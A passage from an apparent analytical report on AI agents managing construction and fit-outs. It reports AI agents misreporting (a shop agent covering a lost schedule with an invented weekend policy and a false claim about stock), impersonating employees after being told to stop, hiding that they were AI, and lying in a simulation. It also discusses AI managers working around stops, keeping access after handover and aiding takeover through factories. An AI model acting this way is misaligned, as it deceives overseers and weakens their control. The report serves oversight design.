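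Other projects are at earlier stages. *Autonomous Equipment Creeps Even Closer to Conventional Jobsites* (Raczon, 2026) describes three self-driving rollers on a runway in Puerto Rico, all supervised by one operator. *MasTec partners to deploy physical AI on renewables projects* (Thibault, 2026) reports that the contractor MasTec agreed in November to use robotic attachments from the startup Gritt on its solar projects, but an agreement isn't evidence of work done. For the fictional data center, robots could plausibly do much of the rough earthmoving today and perhaps some brickwork. The electrical and cooling work, where most of the money goes, would still need human crews.

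### A crane with a language model as monitor

Bedrock's excavators run their own specialized software. A research team at the University of British Columbia has tested something closer to an AI manager that directs machinery, with a language model watching a full-size crane. In Xiao, Lin and Yang (2026), in *Large language model and reinforcement learning based autonomous construction and progress updates*, the crane lifted concrete blocks weighing 2.4 metric tons from its own flatbed onto a retaining wall. The system divided the work as follows:

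1. A planning program chose a path for the block as a series of points in space. The team had trained it by *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.
2. Conventional control software converted each point into movements of the crane's joints.
3. An image program found the block, any obstacles and any people in a camera picture. It raised a warning whenever it detected a person.
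4. ChatGPT 5 received the picture, the crane's position and the image program's results. It wrote progress reports and decided whether the person was close enough for the warning to stand. If it was, the control system suspended the lift until the person left.

The language model therefore played a part in stopping the crane but didn't steer it. About 29 of 35 lifts (83%) succeeded, and each took around four minutes. In the six failures, the block ended up 1 to 3 centimeters off. The researchers blame the control software for these errors, which a worker could correct by guiding the block into place. A human crane operator watched throughout and could take over.

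The crane stopped 2 to 3 seconds after a person entered the work area, including once when a block was in the air. In three seconds, someone walking at 1.4 meters per second covers about 4 meters, and a block swinging toward them at half a meter per second would cover another 1.5 meters. The boundary would therefore have to be at least 5.5 meters from anything the load could hit, plus a margin for the time the crane needs to come to rest. That much clearance is manageable for a retaining wall in an open yard, but hard on a crowded site.

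Letting ChatGPT 5 cancel warnings is a more serious weakness. This prevents unnecessary stops when someone walks past at a safe distance, but if the model judged wrongly, the crane would keep moving toward a person the simpler program had already detected. The researchers don't report how often this happened. On a real site, a separate sensor could stop the crane whenever anyone is within a fixed distance, and the language model could be allowed to add stops but not cancel them.

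Progress reports can also mislead. The system measures progress by how much of the horizontal distance to the target the block has covered:

progress = 1 − (distance left ÷ distance at the start).

A block that starts 10 meters away and has 4 meters left is 60% done. But the measure ignores height, so a block hanging directly above its place on the wall counts as 100% done. ChatGPT 5 also had the picture and the crane's joint positions, so it could in principle detect the error. An owner's dashboard that showed only the percentage could show a lift as finished, and perhaps trigger a payment, too early.

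### Ordering the digging or commanding the diggers

The data center's owner could use robots for the earthworks in two ways. The AI manager could order the work from a firm that runs its own robots, or the project company could rent robots for the AI manager to command.

| | AI manager orders from a robot firm | AI manager commands the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the work area | The firm's site manager, based on the owner's drawings | The AI manager, unless a person fixes the boundary |
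| Who can halt the machines | Workers with an emergency stop and the firm's own staff. The owner has to ask the firm | Workers with an emergency stop, the AI manager, and the owner's staff if they have a separate control |
| Who notices a wrong plan | The firm's surveyor and site manager | Only someone the owner pays to look |
| Who answers for the methods | Mainly the firm | Probably the project company |

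If the AI manager commanded the fleet directly, it would save time on work that changes every hour. If rain floods the east side, it could move every machine west within minutes, without asking the firm for a new price. It could also coordinate the digging with deliveries and concrete work.

An AI manager can direct work from a wrong plan for days before anyone notices. Suppose the earthworks involve 190,000 cubic yards at $10 each, or $1.9 million, and the machines move 4,000 cubic yards a day. The designer shifts the building 200 feet east, but the AI manager keeps using the old drawing. Each day of digging in the wrong place wastes $40,000, and filling the hole with properly compacted soil costs another $30 per cubic yard, or $120,000. If a surveyor checks the position every morning, the mistake costs at most about $160,000. If nobody notices until the lender's inspector makes a visit,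 which happens every ten working days, it could cost $1.6 million, before counting the delay.

Hiring a separate firm gives the owner a second chance to catch this, since the firm's surveyor marks out the site before digging starts. How carefully the firm checks depends partly on how it is paid. A firm with a fixed price for the finished pad loses money if it digs in the wrong place, while one that earns $10 per cubic yard could make money on both the mistake and the repair if it can show that it followed the drawing. The owner should therefore pay for its own survey as well, which might cost $1,500 a day.

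Commanding the fleet also gives the AI manager more power in Turner and colleagues' sense, because control of the machines helps with many more goals than a contract for a pad does. A fleet that can dig the pad can also dig a trench across the access road or a hole under the neighbor's fence. Most of that power is excess, since the task requires only digging the pad.

One way to keep much of the speed while giving the AI manager less power is to use a *geofence*, a virtual boundary that a machine may not cross. Bedrock's chief executive described geofences to ENR as a way to keep autonomous machines away from people. A human surveyor could set the boundary and the maximum depth each week, and software that the AI manager can't change could enforce both. The AI could then assign machines and rearrange the digging within those limits. If it used the old drawing, the machines would stop at the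 boundary instead of digging 200 feet away from the building, and someone would probably notice the error the same morning. This only works if the surveyor takes the boundary from the current drawings and not from the AI manager's copy.

Fleets that organize themselves would make the choice less clear. If the robot firm's software plans the whole job, the AI manager may be ordering work from a company whose site manager understands the digging no better than the owner does. The two arrangements would then differ formally, but the same kind of system would make the decisions in both. Before signing, the owner could ask who at the firm can explain the sequence of work and how many machines that person supervises.

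### Stopping the work

*Stop authority* is the right and practical ability to halt work at once. An owner may have the right but lack the ability, because a letter suspending the contract might take a day to reach the people running the machines. A worker who can press a red button on the excavator stops it within seconds. A site with robots needs both the contractual right to suspend work and the physical button, which has to work even if the AI manager, the network or the robot firm's server has failed.

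The machine's next action should depend on what it was doing. Engineers use the term *safe state* for a condition in which a machine can stay without hurting anyone. An excavator on level ground can stop moving and lower its bucket. A crane carrying a concrete block has to hold the load with its brakes, keep people away and then set the block down under human control, so just cutting its power isn't enough.

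Some work can go hours without reaching a safe stopping point. Concrete begins to harden soon after the trucks arrive. If a crew stops halfway through a slab and the first half sets, the next batch may not bond to it properly, and the engineer may have to order some of the concrete cut out. With ten minutes' notice, the crew can finish at a planned joint instead. An open excavation gets more dangerous with time because rain can fill it or wash out its sides, so a command to halt the site should leave the pumps running and the supports and fences in place.

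Stops also cost money. If a week of delay costs the owner $1 million and the site works 50 hours a week, losing an hour on work that everything else waits for costs $20,000. Suppose a worker suspects that the excavators are about to cut a cable, which would cause $2 million in damage. Stopping for an hour to check is worth it if the chance of hitting the cable is above 1%, and a much smaller chance is enough when someone could get hurt. But the worker may think only about the $20,000 and the foreman's anger. Owners who want people to use their stop authority should agree in advance to pay contractors for stops made in good faith, even for false alarms. Some stops will be unnecessary, and owners probably shouldn't try to eliminate them all.

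Restarting a machine needs rules too. The Rundown reports that a Bedrock excavator that has stopped for a person starts again by itself once the area is clear. That's reasonable if the person was only walking past, but it would be dangerous if they had stopped the machine because the plan was wrong, since the plan would still be wrong after they stepped away. When someone stops a machine on purpose, another person should have to approve the restart, and the AI manager shouldn't be able to.

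Machines that stop can also cause trouble. On July 4, dozens of Waymo cars added to a huge traffic jam in San Francisco because they couldn't find their way through it. Bedrock's chief executive, Boris Sofman, told Construction Dive that his machines run less risk of this because they are spread over sites around the country. That helps less when a fleet works together on one site, where 20 excavators and trucks with the same software fault could all stop at once and block the only road an ambulance can use. The site plan should keep that road out of the machines' work area, and someone on site should know how to drive them away by hand.

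Shutting down the AI manager doesn't necessarily stop work on the site. If the owner switches the AI off at noon, the excavators and crews may continue with the plan they received at eleven. The machines could be set to park safely unless a control system run by people renews their permission every few minutes. The crews would need a human superintendent who can take over the schedule. Otherwise, an owner might hesitate to switch off a misbehaving AI because the site can't function without it.

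The AI manager also has to accept the decision. If its developers scored it on finishing buildings on time, each stop would lower its score, and it might learn to send the work to another crew while the first one waits. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, requires them to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Even a model that follows such a code could leave a trench open or a load hanging when it shuts down, so the owner still has to plan how work on the site will stop.

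The superintendent could test that plan with a monthly drill, halting the whole site at a safe moment without warning the AI manager and timing how long each machine takes to stop. If 19 of 20 machines stop within five seconds and the last keeps digging because it lost its radio link, the owner has found the fault at a cost of perhaps $5,000 in lost time.

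## What AI agents did when they fitted out real premises

A fit-out makes an empty space usable, for example by painting a shop, assembling its furniture and connecting its internet. Andon Labs, a ten-person startup in San Francisco, has let AI agents organize fit-outs with real money. These jobs involved no cranes or foundations, so they test only part of what an AI manager would do on the data center. But the agents had to find tradespeople, deal with officials and spend a company's money, and the company kept some rights for itself.

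Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded Andon Labs to test what AI agents do outside the laboratory. In an interview for Latent Space's *Reality*, Petersson said that basically the same agent runs the company's office, shop and café, though the underlying language models differ.

### Bengt and the gym

Bengt, the office agent, had the most freedom. According to Petersson, it had email and spending "without any limits", internet access, a terminal for writing code, a phone number and a camera, but the staff monitored it closely.

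Andon Labs asked its AI agent, Bengt, to get a gym assembled. According to the company's post *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, Bengt found a worker online, gave him instructions by phone, watched his progress through the camera, paid him and left a good review. The post doesn't name the model behind Bengt. *How AI controls people (and so can you)*, a secondhand account from the children's coding school ProgKids, adds that the gym was on the office roof and that Andon Labs had already bought the equipment. It also reports that Bengt got eight refusals on Taskrabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, before finding the worker on Yelp.

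Bengt didn't tell the worker, Vadim, that it was an AI or that it was watching him. Vadim had guessed that it was an AI because it "sounded like a bot" on the phone. When Andon Labs called him afterward, he had no complaints, perhaps partly because Bengt had paid him ten times the minimum wage.

Andon Labs considers it an ethical mistake not to have told workers that their instructions came from an AI, but the omission could also have made the work worse. Workers who know they are taking instructions from software with one camera can point out what the camera misses, such as a loose bolt behind a bench.

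The job needed very little authority. Bengt had to contact strangers, see the roof and pay one person, and a prepaid card holding the fee would have covered the payment. The unlimited budget mattered more on another task, when the team asked Bengt to train a face-recognition program on them. Backlund recalls that Bengt began offering to buy staff things from Amazon if they posed for the camera. Nobody had told it to pay for cooperation. The offers were harmless and the pictures served the assigned task, but an AI manager with a large budget could make similar offers to a site superintendent.

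### Luna and the San Francisco shop

Andon Market, a gift shop, opened in San Francisco on April 10, 2026. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave a debit card to Luna, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They told it to make a profit. The rent comes to $270,000 over three years, 2.7 times the sum in Luna's account.

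Luna also had a phone number, email, internet access and a view through the security cameras. According to Andon Labs' account, relayed in Ryan's *Will AI Store Managers Be Better Than Human Ones?*, Luna spent its first five minutes setting up profiles on three job sites, writing a job description and uploading the company's articles of incorporation to show that the business was real. Luna therefore used Andon Labs' legal identity from the start. According to AI Directory's *Andon Labs opens San Francisco store managed by AI agent Luna*, it then found painters and furniture assemblers through Yelp, commissioned a mural and arranged trash collection.

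The agent was worse at scheduling people. Moneywise's *'It feels dystopian'* reports that Luna arranged for a technician and an Andon Labs employee to be at the shop early on a Sunday morning, when the employee wasn't due to work. A technician who finds the shop locked can come back on Monday, but the same mistake with a crew that tests switchgear at the data center could delay the work by weeks, because these specialists have other bookings.

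People did at least some of the permit work. In SFist's *New boutique in SF's Cow Hollow is completely run by AI* (2026), Petersson says "We helped her a bit in the initial setup", gives the lease as an example, and says that Luna sometimes struggled with legal matters like permits. He doesn't say which permits, or whether Luna filed any without help, so the shop is poor evidence that an AI can get a project's permits by itself.

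The founders also overstate Luna's independence. Petersson told USA Today that, apart from the lease, Luna "has full autonomy", and Fortune (2026) reports that he describes Andon Labs' projects as having zero human "decision-makers". But Moneywise reports that the company's operations team still approves significant purchases. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post under Luna's name, lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that no human approved beforehand, and says that Luna consults "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. These accounts are compatible if Luna had something like a per-order limit. Luna's own account should be treated with some caution, because Luna told an NBC reporter that the shop sold tea and then emailed to admit that it didn't.

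Luna had the most real authority over staff. The founders told Good Morning America that they only observed while it interviewed and hired people, even when it rejected candidates they liked. But Andon Labs is the legal employer of both workers and guarantees their pay. According to Luna's post, the agent could "technically" fire them, but legally any dismissal would be the company's act. Luna also didn't volunteer to applicants that it was an AI, because it reasoned that disclosure would deter good candidates. Andon Labs had written after the gym job that it would make sure Bengt disclosed this next time.

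The most instructive failure for construction involved the staff schedule. Backlund told Latent Space that Luna lost track of its scheduling tool and began keeping the schedule in its own notes, which became messy. The shop then stayed closed at weekends. When someone asked whether the shop was open that day, Luna replied that it now took weekends off so everyone could recharge. The scheduling tool still showed people booked to work.

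An owner who looked only at the official schedule would have thought the shop was open, and one who asked Luna would have heard about a sensible staffing policy. On the data center, an AI manager could likewise keep two schedules, one with electricians due on Saturday and the other with nobody due. If the general contractor kept a daily count of who came through the gate, it would reveal the discrepancy within a day, whereas asking the AI manager for an explanation might not.

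### Mona and the Stockholm café

Andon Labs chose Stockholm for its café partly because of permits. Petersson told Latent Space that permits to sell food would have taken about four months in San Francisco, compared with two weeks in Stockholm. The company's AI agents had looked for a fast way to do it in San Francisco and found none. San Francisco's permit system limited the project, but the company could avoid it by opening elsewhere. Data center developers also compare locations, and an AI manager could compare hundreds of them for its owner.

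Here too, people found the premises and signed the lease. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that the company then handed the lease and some starting capital to the agent, Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini, reportedly version 3.1 Pro. The Durango Herald puts the original budget at a little over $21,000. The team told Mona to run the café profitably, work out the details itself and ask for new tools if it needed them.

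Mona turned the lease into a list of tasks. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, the urgent ones included registering the food business, getting the landlord's approvals and meeting the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. The Star's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that Mona set up electricity and internet contracts and secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating. Of the permit roles described earlier, Mona filled those of preparer and submitter. The permit holder was presumably the café's operating company, which The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* identifies as Vectorview AB.

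The café's electricity contract runs for three years, according to Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment*, though nobody knew how long the experiment would last. A spending limit that counts only the first payment can fail to block a commitment like this. If electricity cost $300 a month, for example, the first bill would be small, but the full term would come to $10,800, about half of Mona's starting budget. The data center's purchasing program should therefore count the whole term of a lease, rental or service contract, plus any fee for ending it early.

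Mona applied for outdoor seating through an online service run by the police. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the company's account, in which Mona sketched the seating area without having seen the street. The police sent the application back for revision, and Mona eventually got the permit. A barista could easily have photographed the street for Mona. An AI manager applying to close a road for the data center's transformer delivery would need similar help from someone on site, and should have to attach a recent photograph or a surveyor's drawing.

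Willison objects that such experiments take time from people who never agreed to take part, including the police officers who read the sketch and the suppliers who got emails headed "EMERGENCY" when Mona was trying to undo a mistake. He wants a human operator to check any outgoing action that affects other people. Checking every email would remove much of the benefit of using an agent. But spending ten minutes checking an application to an authority hardly delays a permit that takes two weeks, and one returned application can waste days.

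### Identity as a limit

Mona could file the seating application because the police service didn't require BankID, the electronic identity that Swedish banks issue to individuals. When a service does require it, a person has to log in or sign. This barrier is practical as well as legal, since an agent can't get past a cryptographic check by persuasion.

Email has no such barrier. PYMNTS reports that Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would respond faster to a human. After being told to stop, Mona did it again under another employee's name. Mona may have read the instruction as covering only the first employee, or may have ignored it.

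Impersonation would be much more dangerous on the data center. Suppose a building official asks whether the structural engineer has approved a thinner slab, and the AI manager replies in the engineer's name. The official might let the work continue even though the engineer has never heard of the change. Mail software that the AI manager can't alter could put a fixed sender name and a notice on every message the manager sends, and block any signed in someone else's name. The building department could also accept technical answers only through the engineer's own account.

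Andon Labs found that recent Claude models lied and formed price cartels in a simulation where agents run competing vending machines. Petersson told Latent Space that models from Google and OpenAI didn't behave this way, yet Mona, running on a Google model, then impersonated two people. This doesn't prove the simulation wrong, because lying to beat a competitor is different from using someone else's name to hurry an official. But an owner shouldn't relax the controls on an AI manager just because its model behaved well in a different kind of test.

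### Who held which rights

The table combines the three trials. Some entries in the third column follow from the legal position of a tenant or employer.

| Kind of control | The AI agents | Andon Labs or its operating company | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | Planned and used the space | Signed the leases for the shop and café | Title to the leased buildings, and the landlord's approvals |
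| Money | Spent from the company's funds | Owned the funds and approved Luna's significant purchases | The bank's right to refuse a payment |
| Contracts | Chose suppliers and tradespeople and agreed terms | Owed the money | A supplier's or worker's right to refuse |
| Permits | Mona prepared and submitted applications. Luna's exact part is unclear | Helped Luna, and presumably held the permits | The authority's decision |
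| Workers | Selected them, gave instructions and set schedules | Employed and paid the shop and café staff | A worker's right to quit |
| Information | Kept schedules and read the cameras | Read messages and logs | What happened out of sight of the cameras |

The agents did much of the choosing and arranging but held almost none of the formal rights. Andon Labs could have canceled a card or closed an account, and the agents would have had no legal claim to either. This protected the company's ownership, and every lease and bank account stayed with its rightful holder, but alcohol licensing officials still received emails under false names.

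Emrah Karakaya, an academic at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, told UNB that a food safety problem would raise questions about responsibility. The formal arrangement gives an injured customer a company to sue, but it doesn't settle which person at that company should have noticed the problem. On a building site, that person needs to be identified before work starts.

### How little authority would have been enough

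The trials show that the agents had enough authority for these jobs, but not that they needed all of it. To find the minimum, Andon Labs would have had to remove rights one at a time until the work suffered. Instead, it gave Bengt an unlimited budget for a job that needed one modest payment.

People kept the right to sign the leases, employ the staff and approve Luna's larger purchases, and the shop and the café still opened. A person could probably have signed the three-year electricity contract too, which would have taken a few minutes. Taking away the agents' phone and email, their information about the premises or their ability to make small purchases would have been harder, because a human would then have been doing most of the coordination.

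In terms of the four levels of authority, this suggests an agent that acts within limits on small purchases and bookings, and prepares documents for a human to sign for almost everything else. The evidence comes from one small job and two premises, and the company was always available to help. Nobody measured how many hours that help took, so the trials can't show how much human labor such an agent saves.

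### From a café to a data center

Luna's $100,000 is one five-thousandth of the data center's budget, and Mona's $21,000 is less than one twenty-thousandth. The difference in size matters because the data center's commitments depend on each other. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and the staff put some of its odder purchases on a shelf for customers to laugh at. If an AI manager ordered cooling units that didn't fit the data center's pipes, the owner might have to redesign the plant room, repeat the permit review and pay crews to wait.

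A fit-out also lacks many of the people who share control of a large project. The trials had no construction lender and no general contractor with its own crews, and none of the accounts mentions an engineer sealing drawings. On a large project, these people would catch some of the AI manager's mistakes, but the AI would also have to get their agreement, which is harder than hiring a painter.

Close monitoring is easier at this scale too. According to Luna's post, it makes dozens of decisions a day, which one person can skim. Backlund told Latent Space that the team reads some of the logs itself, has AI models read others and is probably missing some things. If an AI manager made 200 schedule changes a day, on top of its orders and filings, far more of its logs would go unread.

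Andon Labs also has reasons to prefer trials that attract attention. *Andon Labs*, a profile on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator, describes the company's aim as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". Petersson told Latent Space that the company picks projects that sound fun and would choose its next type of business by what tells the story best. The founders give a more serious motive in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). They say AI-run businesses are coming anyway, and they would rather run the first ones while watching every interaction. The company may have both motives. It has been open about embarrassing failures, but funny failures are also good publicity, and it probably wouldn't publish a blog post about a dull month in which an agent waited for signatures.

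Publicity may also change how people treat the agent. According to Luna's post, some customers come out of curiosity. A supplier might be unusually patient for the same reason, but a concrete firm with six other customers wouldn't be. The founders call the shop and the café a sample of two, too small to show which models can make a profit.

Newer models will probably make fewer clumsy mistakes, so the eggs and the missed appointments are weak evidence against using an AI manager today. An AI manager's reliance on a company's legal identity should last longer, because it comes from law and login systems.

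A trial closer to the data center would be something like a $5 million warehouse, built for an owner who gains nothing from publicity. The owner could start by letting the AI manager only give advice, then raise its per-order spending limit every two months, recording delays, errors and hours of human review at each level. An outside researcher should keep the logs so that the uneventful months are published too.

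## What a finished building, or many of them, adds to an AI's power

The gift shop and the café gave Luna and Mona almost nothing they could use for another purpose. Some buildings would give an AI more, and for those the end of construction matters more than the spending limits during it.

An AI manager's power during construction shrinks as it spends the budget, and its remaining authority ends with its contract. The power that comes with the finished building starts at about that point and lasts for decades. Organizing the work doesn't entitle the AI manager to that power, just as building a bank doesn't entitle a contractor to the deposits. The manager gains it only by keeping some control over the building or what the building produces.

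### Three buildings under one contract

Suppose three owners each spend $500 million and give an AI manager the same authority. It can spend up to $2 million per order and $10 million between reviews, and it has no role after handover. One owner builds housing, one builds the data center and one builds a factory that makes robots.

The housing comes to 1,250 homes at $400,000 each. An AI that kept control of the locks and the heating could make the tenants miserable, and one that collected the rent could steal it. But the homes wouldn't help it run more copies of itself or build anything else.

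The data center could run many copies of the AI. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) that a server with eight AI chips costs about $275,000, and that its share of the building, power, cooling and networking adds about $150,000, for a total of about $425,000. At $150,000 of building per server, the fictional data center could hold about 3,300 servers, which would cost another $900 million. Binder calculates that one server could replace about 130 people working normal hours, so the whole building could replace about 430,000. That number depends on Carlsmith's estimate of how much computing matches a human brain, and the plausible range around that estimate spans a factor of 10,000. It also applies only to an AI that can do those people's jobs.

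An AI manager that controls the cooling could shut the servers down, which would give it leverage over whoever rents them. To use the servers' computing capacity itself, it would need accounts on them and a copy of its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which developers normally guard.

The robot factory's power comes from the robots it makes. Binder assumes that a robot costing $30,000 and working nearly around the clock could replace about four manual workers. If the factory made 10,000 such robots a year, one year's output could do the physical work of 40,000 people, including building a second factory. If the owner sells the robots to a thousand customers, that capacity is spread among them. But if the AI manager could still command the robots after the sale, it would have a workforce that was not mentioned in any construction contract.

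The three contracts look identical, and the spending limits protect the owners equally well. So the effort put into handover should depend on what the building can do, not what it cost.

### Handover step by step

Handover begins with testing. *Cyber Security* (2024), from the Society of American Military Engineers, starts security checks on a building's control systems in the planning phase and continues them after the owner accepts the facility. The engineers who deliberately make the cooling fail to test the building should also disable all the AI manager's accounts for 72 hours while the building runs under load. If an alarm stops arriving, some part of the building depends on the AI in a way nobody had documented.

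Builders often fit temporary lock cylinders during construction, and replacing them makes every construction key useless at once. The owner should likewise erase the whole list of electronic badges and issue new ones. Deleting only the names that look like contractors could leave a working badge behind, because an AI manager that ran the gate could have registered one under any name.

The building-control credentials matter most in a data center, where software opens valves, starts generators and unlocks doors. A US military specification published by WBDG, an online library of building standards, shows what careful owners ask for. Where the equipment supports it, each account must belong to one specific user, and there must be at least three levels of access: reading only, operating the system, and operating it and creating accounts. For the more sensitive systems, temporary accounts expire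 after 72 hours, and other accounts on computers expire after 35 days without use.

These rules work for people who leave and forget about their accounts. A program that logs in every night to collect temperatures never goes 35 days without use, so its account would stay active. An AI manager that once had the highest access level could also have created other accounts, so changing its password may not remove its access. The new operator should delete every account and create the ones it needs.

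Dark Reading's *Lights Out* describes how attackers locked a German engineering firm out of the devices in a building system, even though the ownership of the devices hadn't changed. The attackers entered through a connection left open to the internet, wiped the devices and then locked them with their own key.

The *as-built records* show what the builder actually installed, which always differs somewhat from the design. IFMA's checklist for facility managers, *17 Steps to Securing Your Operational Technology and Supporting IT Infrastructure*, requires these records to match the system's current configuration. The military specification requires more than this. The contractor must supply a full recovery copy of each computer and the source code of any custom programs on the controllers, test that the backups work, and provide software licenses in the name of the government or the site. By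 default, the licenses must last at least five years.

With those items, the owner can wipe a controller and rebuild it without help from whoever programmed it. But a backup made by the AI manager also preserves anything the AI manager hid in it, so an independent controls engineer should read the custom code before anyone relies on the backup.

The last step is signing maintenance contracts, which often reopen access that the earlier steps closed. *Hackers Don’t Need Your Passwords. They Just Need Your HVAC Contractor* (2026) describes how attackers stole the card data of 40 million Target customers in 2013. They used a login stolen from Fazio Mechanical, a small contractor that serviced the stores' refrigeration. Fazio had remote access for monitoring, and nothing separated that access from the payment systems, so the login reached much further than refrigeration work required.

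### How influence could outlast the contract

An AI manager could keep its influence over a building after construction ends without hiding anything. Suppose that in the last month of construction, when everyone is busy, it recommends a ten-year maintenance contract with a firm that uses software from the AI's own vendor. The price is fair and a person signs the contract. The AI manager's job then ends, but a copy of the same model monitors the cooling, orders the spare parts and advises on when to replace the chillers.

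The operator could also come to depend on the AI manager without anyone planning it. Asking the AI why the pipes on the east side run at an odd height is easier than looking it up, so the operator keeps asking, and after a year can't manage without it. Whether or not the dependence was planned, the remedy is to require the operator to choose the maintenance firm separately, using bids the AI manager didn't prepare, and to open remote access only when a technician asks for it and someone on site agrees.

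A clean transfer therefore needs a trial period without the AI manager before the vendor is paid in full. The owner could hold back part of the fee until the building has run for two weeks with all the AI's access cut off. Two independent engineers could delete the accounts, read the custom code and supervise the trial. At 120 hours each and $200 an hour, they would cost $48,000, or about 0.01% of the budget. The least disruptive time to do this is before the tenant's servers arrive, when shutting off the cooling for a day harms nobody.

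A two-week trial is better at revealing dependence than sabotage, because a program designed to do nothing for six months would pass. Rebuilding the controllers from code that an engineer has read is a stronger safeguard, but it depends on how carefully the engineer read the code, and 40,000 lines of valve logic are hard to read carefully.

### From one robot factory to an industrial explosion

A careless handover matters more if the building can help produce other buildings. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar point out that many of the ways AI might overthrow humanity involve it controlling new physical infrastructure. They expect the loop to develop in three stages.

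In the first, AI directs human labor. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI can advise each of them in real time and coordinate large projects. An AI manager that tells trades when to start is a modest version of this. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output could rise about tenfold:

- Workers could become about 2 times as productive, because studies within firms find that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
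- Organizations could become about 3 times as productive, because top firms are about that far above the average.
- The number of manual workers could grow about 2 times as people leave office jobs that AI has taken over.

The product is 12, which *The Industrial Explosion* rounds to 10. These factors probably overlap, since top firms do well partly because they hire good workers. A reader of the paper also doubted that the manual workforce could double quickly, because manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide. Without that doubling, the gain is sixfold. Correcting for the overlap as well leaves perhaps a three- or fourfold gain, which would still be an enormous change.

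In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and the natural measure of speed is the *doubling time*, which is how long the number of robots and other machines takes to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate it in two ways.

One estimate starts with US manufacturers, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, they would take about two years to produce as much capital as they have. Better direction by AI might make this two to four times faster, cutting the time to a year or less. Counting the cost of human labor would lengthen the estimate, while running automated factories all night would shorten it.

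The other starts with a single robot. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a robot costing $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes existing factory space, and doubling the number of robots means building new factories quickly. Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to one or two years to account for this, then lower it to about a year because AI would do the design and planning cheaply. Elsewhere in the same appendix they write "a few years", which suggests the figure is loose. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

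The third stage is nanotechnology, machines that build things on an atomic scale. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar think machines might eventually double in days or weeks. Nobody knows how to build such machines, so an owner planning a factory in 2026 can ignore this stage.

### Binder's estimate and the objections to it

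In August, Binder (2026) reached a similar figure for the second stage in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, using much more detailed data: the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He used them to calculate how fast the remaining economy of mines, mills and factories could reproduce itself if robots and computers replaced all the workers. He found that physical output could double roughly every year.

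The posts behind the article give the growth rates. For steady growth,

doubling time = 0.693 ÷ yearly growth rate.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that the economy would grow at a rate of 0.59 a year, doubling every 1.2 years, if factories ran as hard as they would in a national emergency. The estimate allows for $30,000 robots, more expensive mining and an average delay of six months before a new structure becomes useful. It assumes that AI can do all the necessary work, that technology does not otherwise improve and that nobody consumes any of the output. If people consumed half of it, the economy would double every 20 months. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder lets production methods adapt to cheap robots and gets a doubling time of four to eight months.

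He doesn't expect growth to reach this speed immediately. Today's economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them, so total output would take several years to double the first time, and electricity generation would take about four years.

The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, and it supports their arithmetic more than their assumptions. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting their factory calculation, and both estimates use US government data on how much capital factories need.

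Several readers raised the oldest objection, that robot factories need land, ore and energy, and that the prices of these would soar. Binder answers that mining is only about 1% of output, so even much more expensive ore would slow growth very little. Oil would run short, and at today's costs an economy that gave up fossil fuels would double closer to every two years. He says less about land, perhaps because the world has plenty of it, but a factory needs land with a road, a large power connection and neighbors who don't object, which is much scarcer.

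His model also leaves out permits. Its six-month delay covers construction, while a project like the data center might wait years for a grid connection. Owners can apply early, so a long wait would postpone growth more than slow it, unless the queue got longer. The queue probably would get longer, because applications that doubled every year would soon exceed what reviewers could handle. Binder replies that permissive places would take business from strict ones, and that a ban would have to cover every country. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, make a similar point about global coordination, though they also count regulation among the more serious obstacles. They think widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century is about as likely as not.

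Supply chains are harder to judge. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a reader suggested that the most advanced computer chips would be the bottleneck, because the industry is complex and its equipment has to be ordered years in advance. Binder disagrees because chips are a small share of the capital the economy would need, but he concedes that he hasn't examined this in detail and that the problem could be hidden inside a larger category. Even a breakdown into 402 industries is too coarse to show some delays. The data center can't open without transformers, for example, but an average for the electrical equipment industry doesn't show how long one factory's waiting list is.

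Economists mostly object that some tasks will stay manual. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as a chain of tasks that can't replace each other, so the slowest task limits total output. A builder with unlimited concrete but only one electrician finishes buildings at the electrician's pace. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth in the model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

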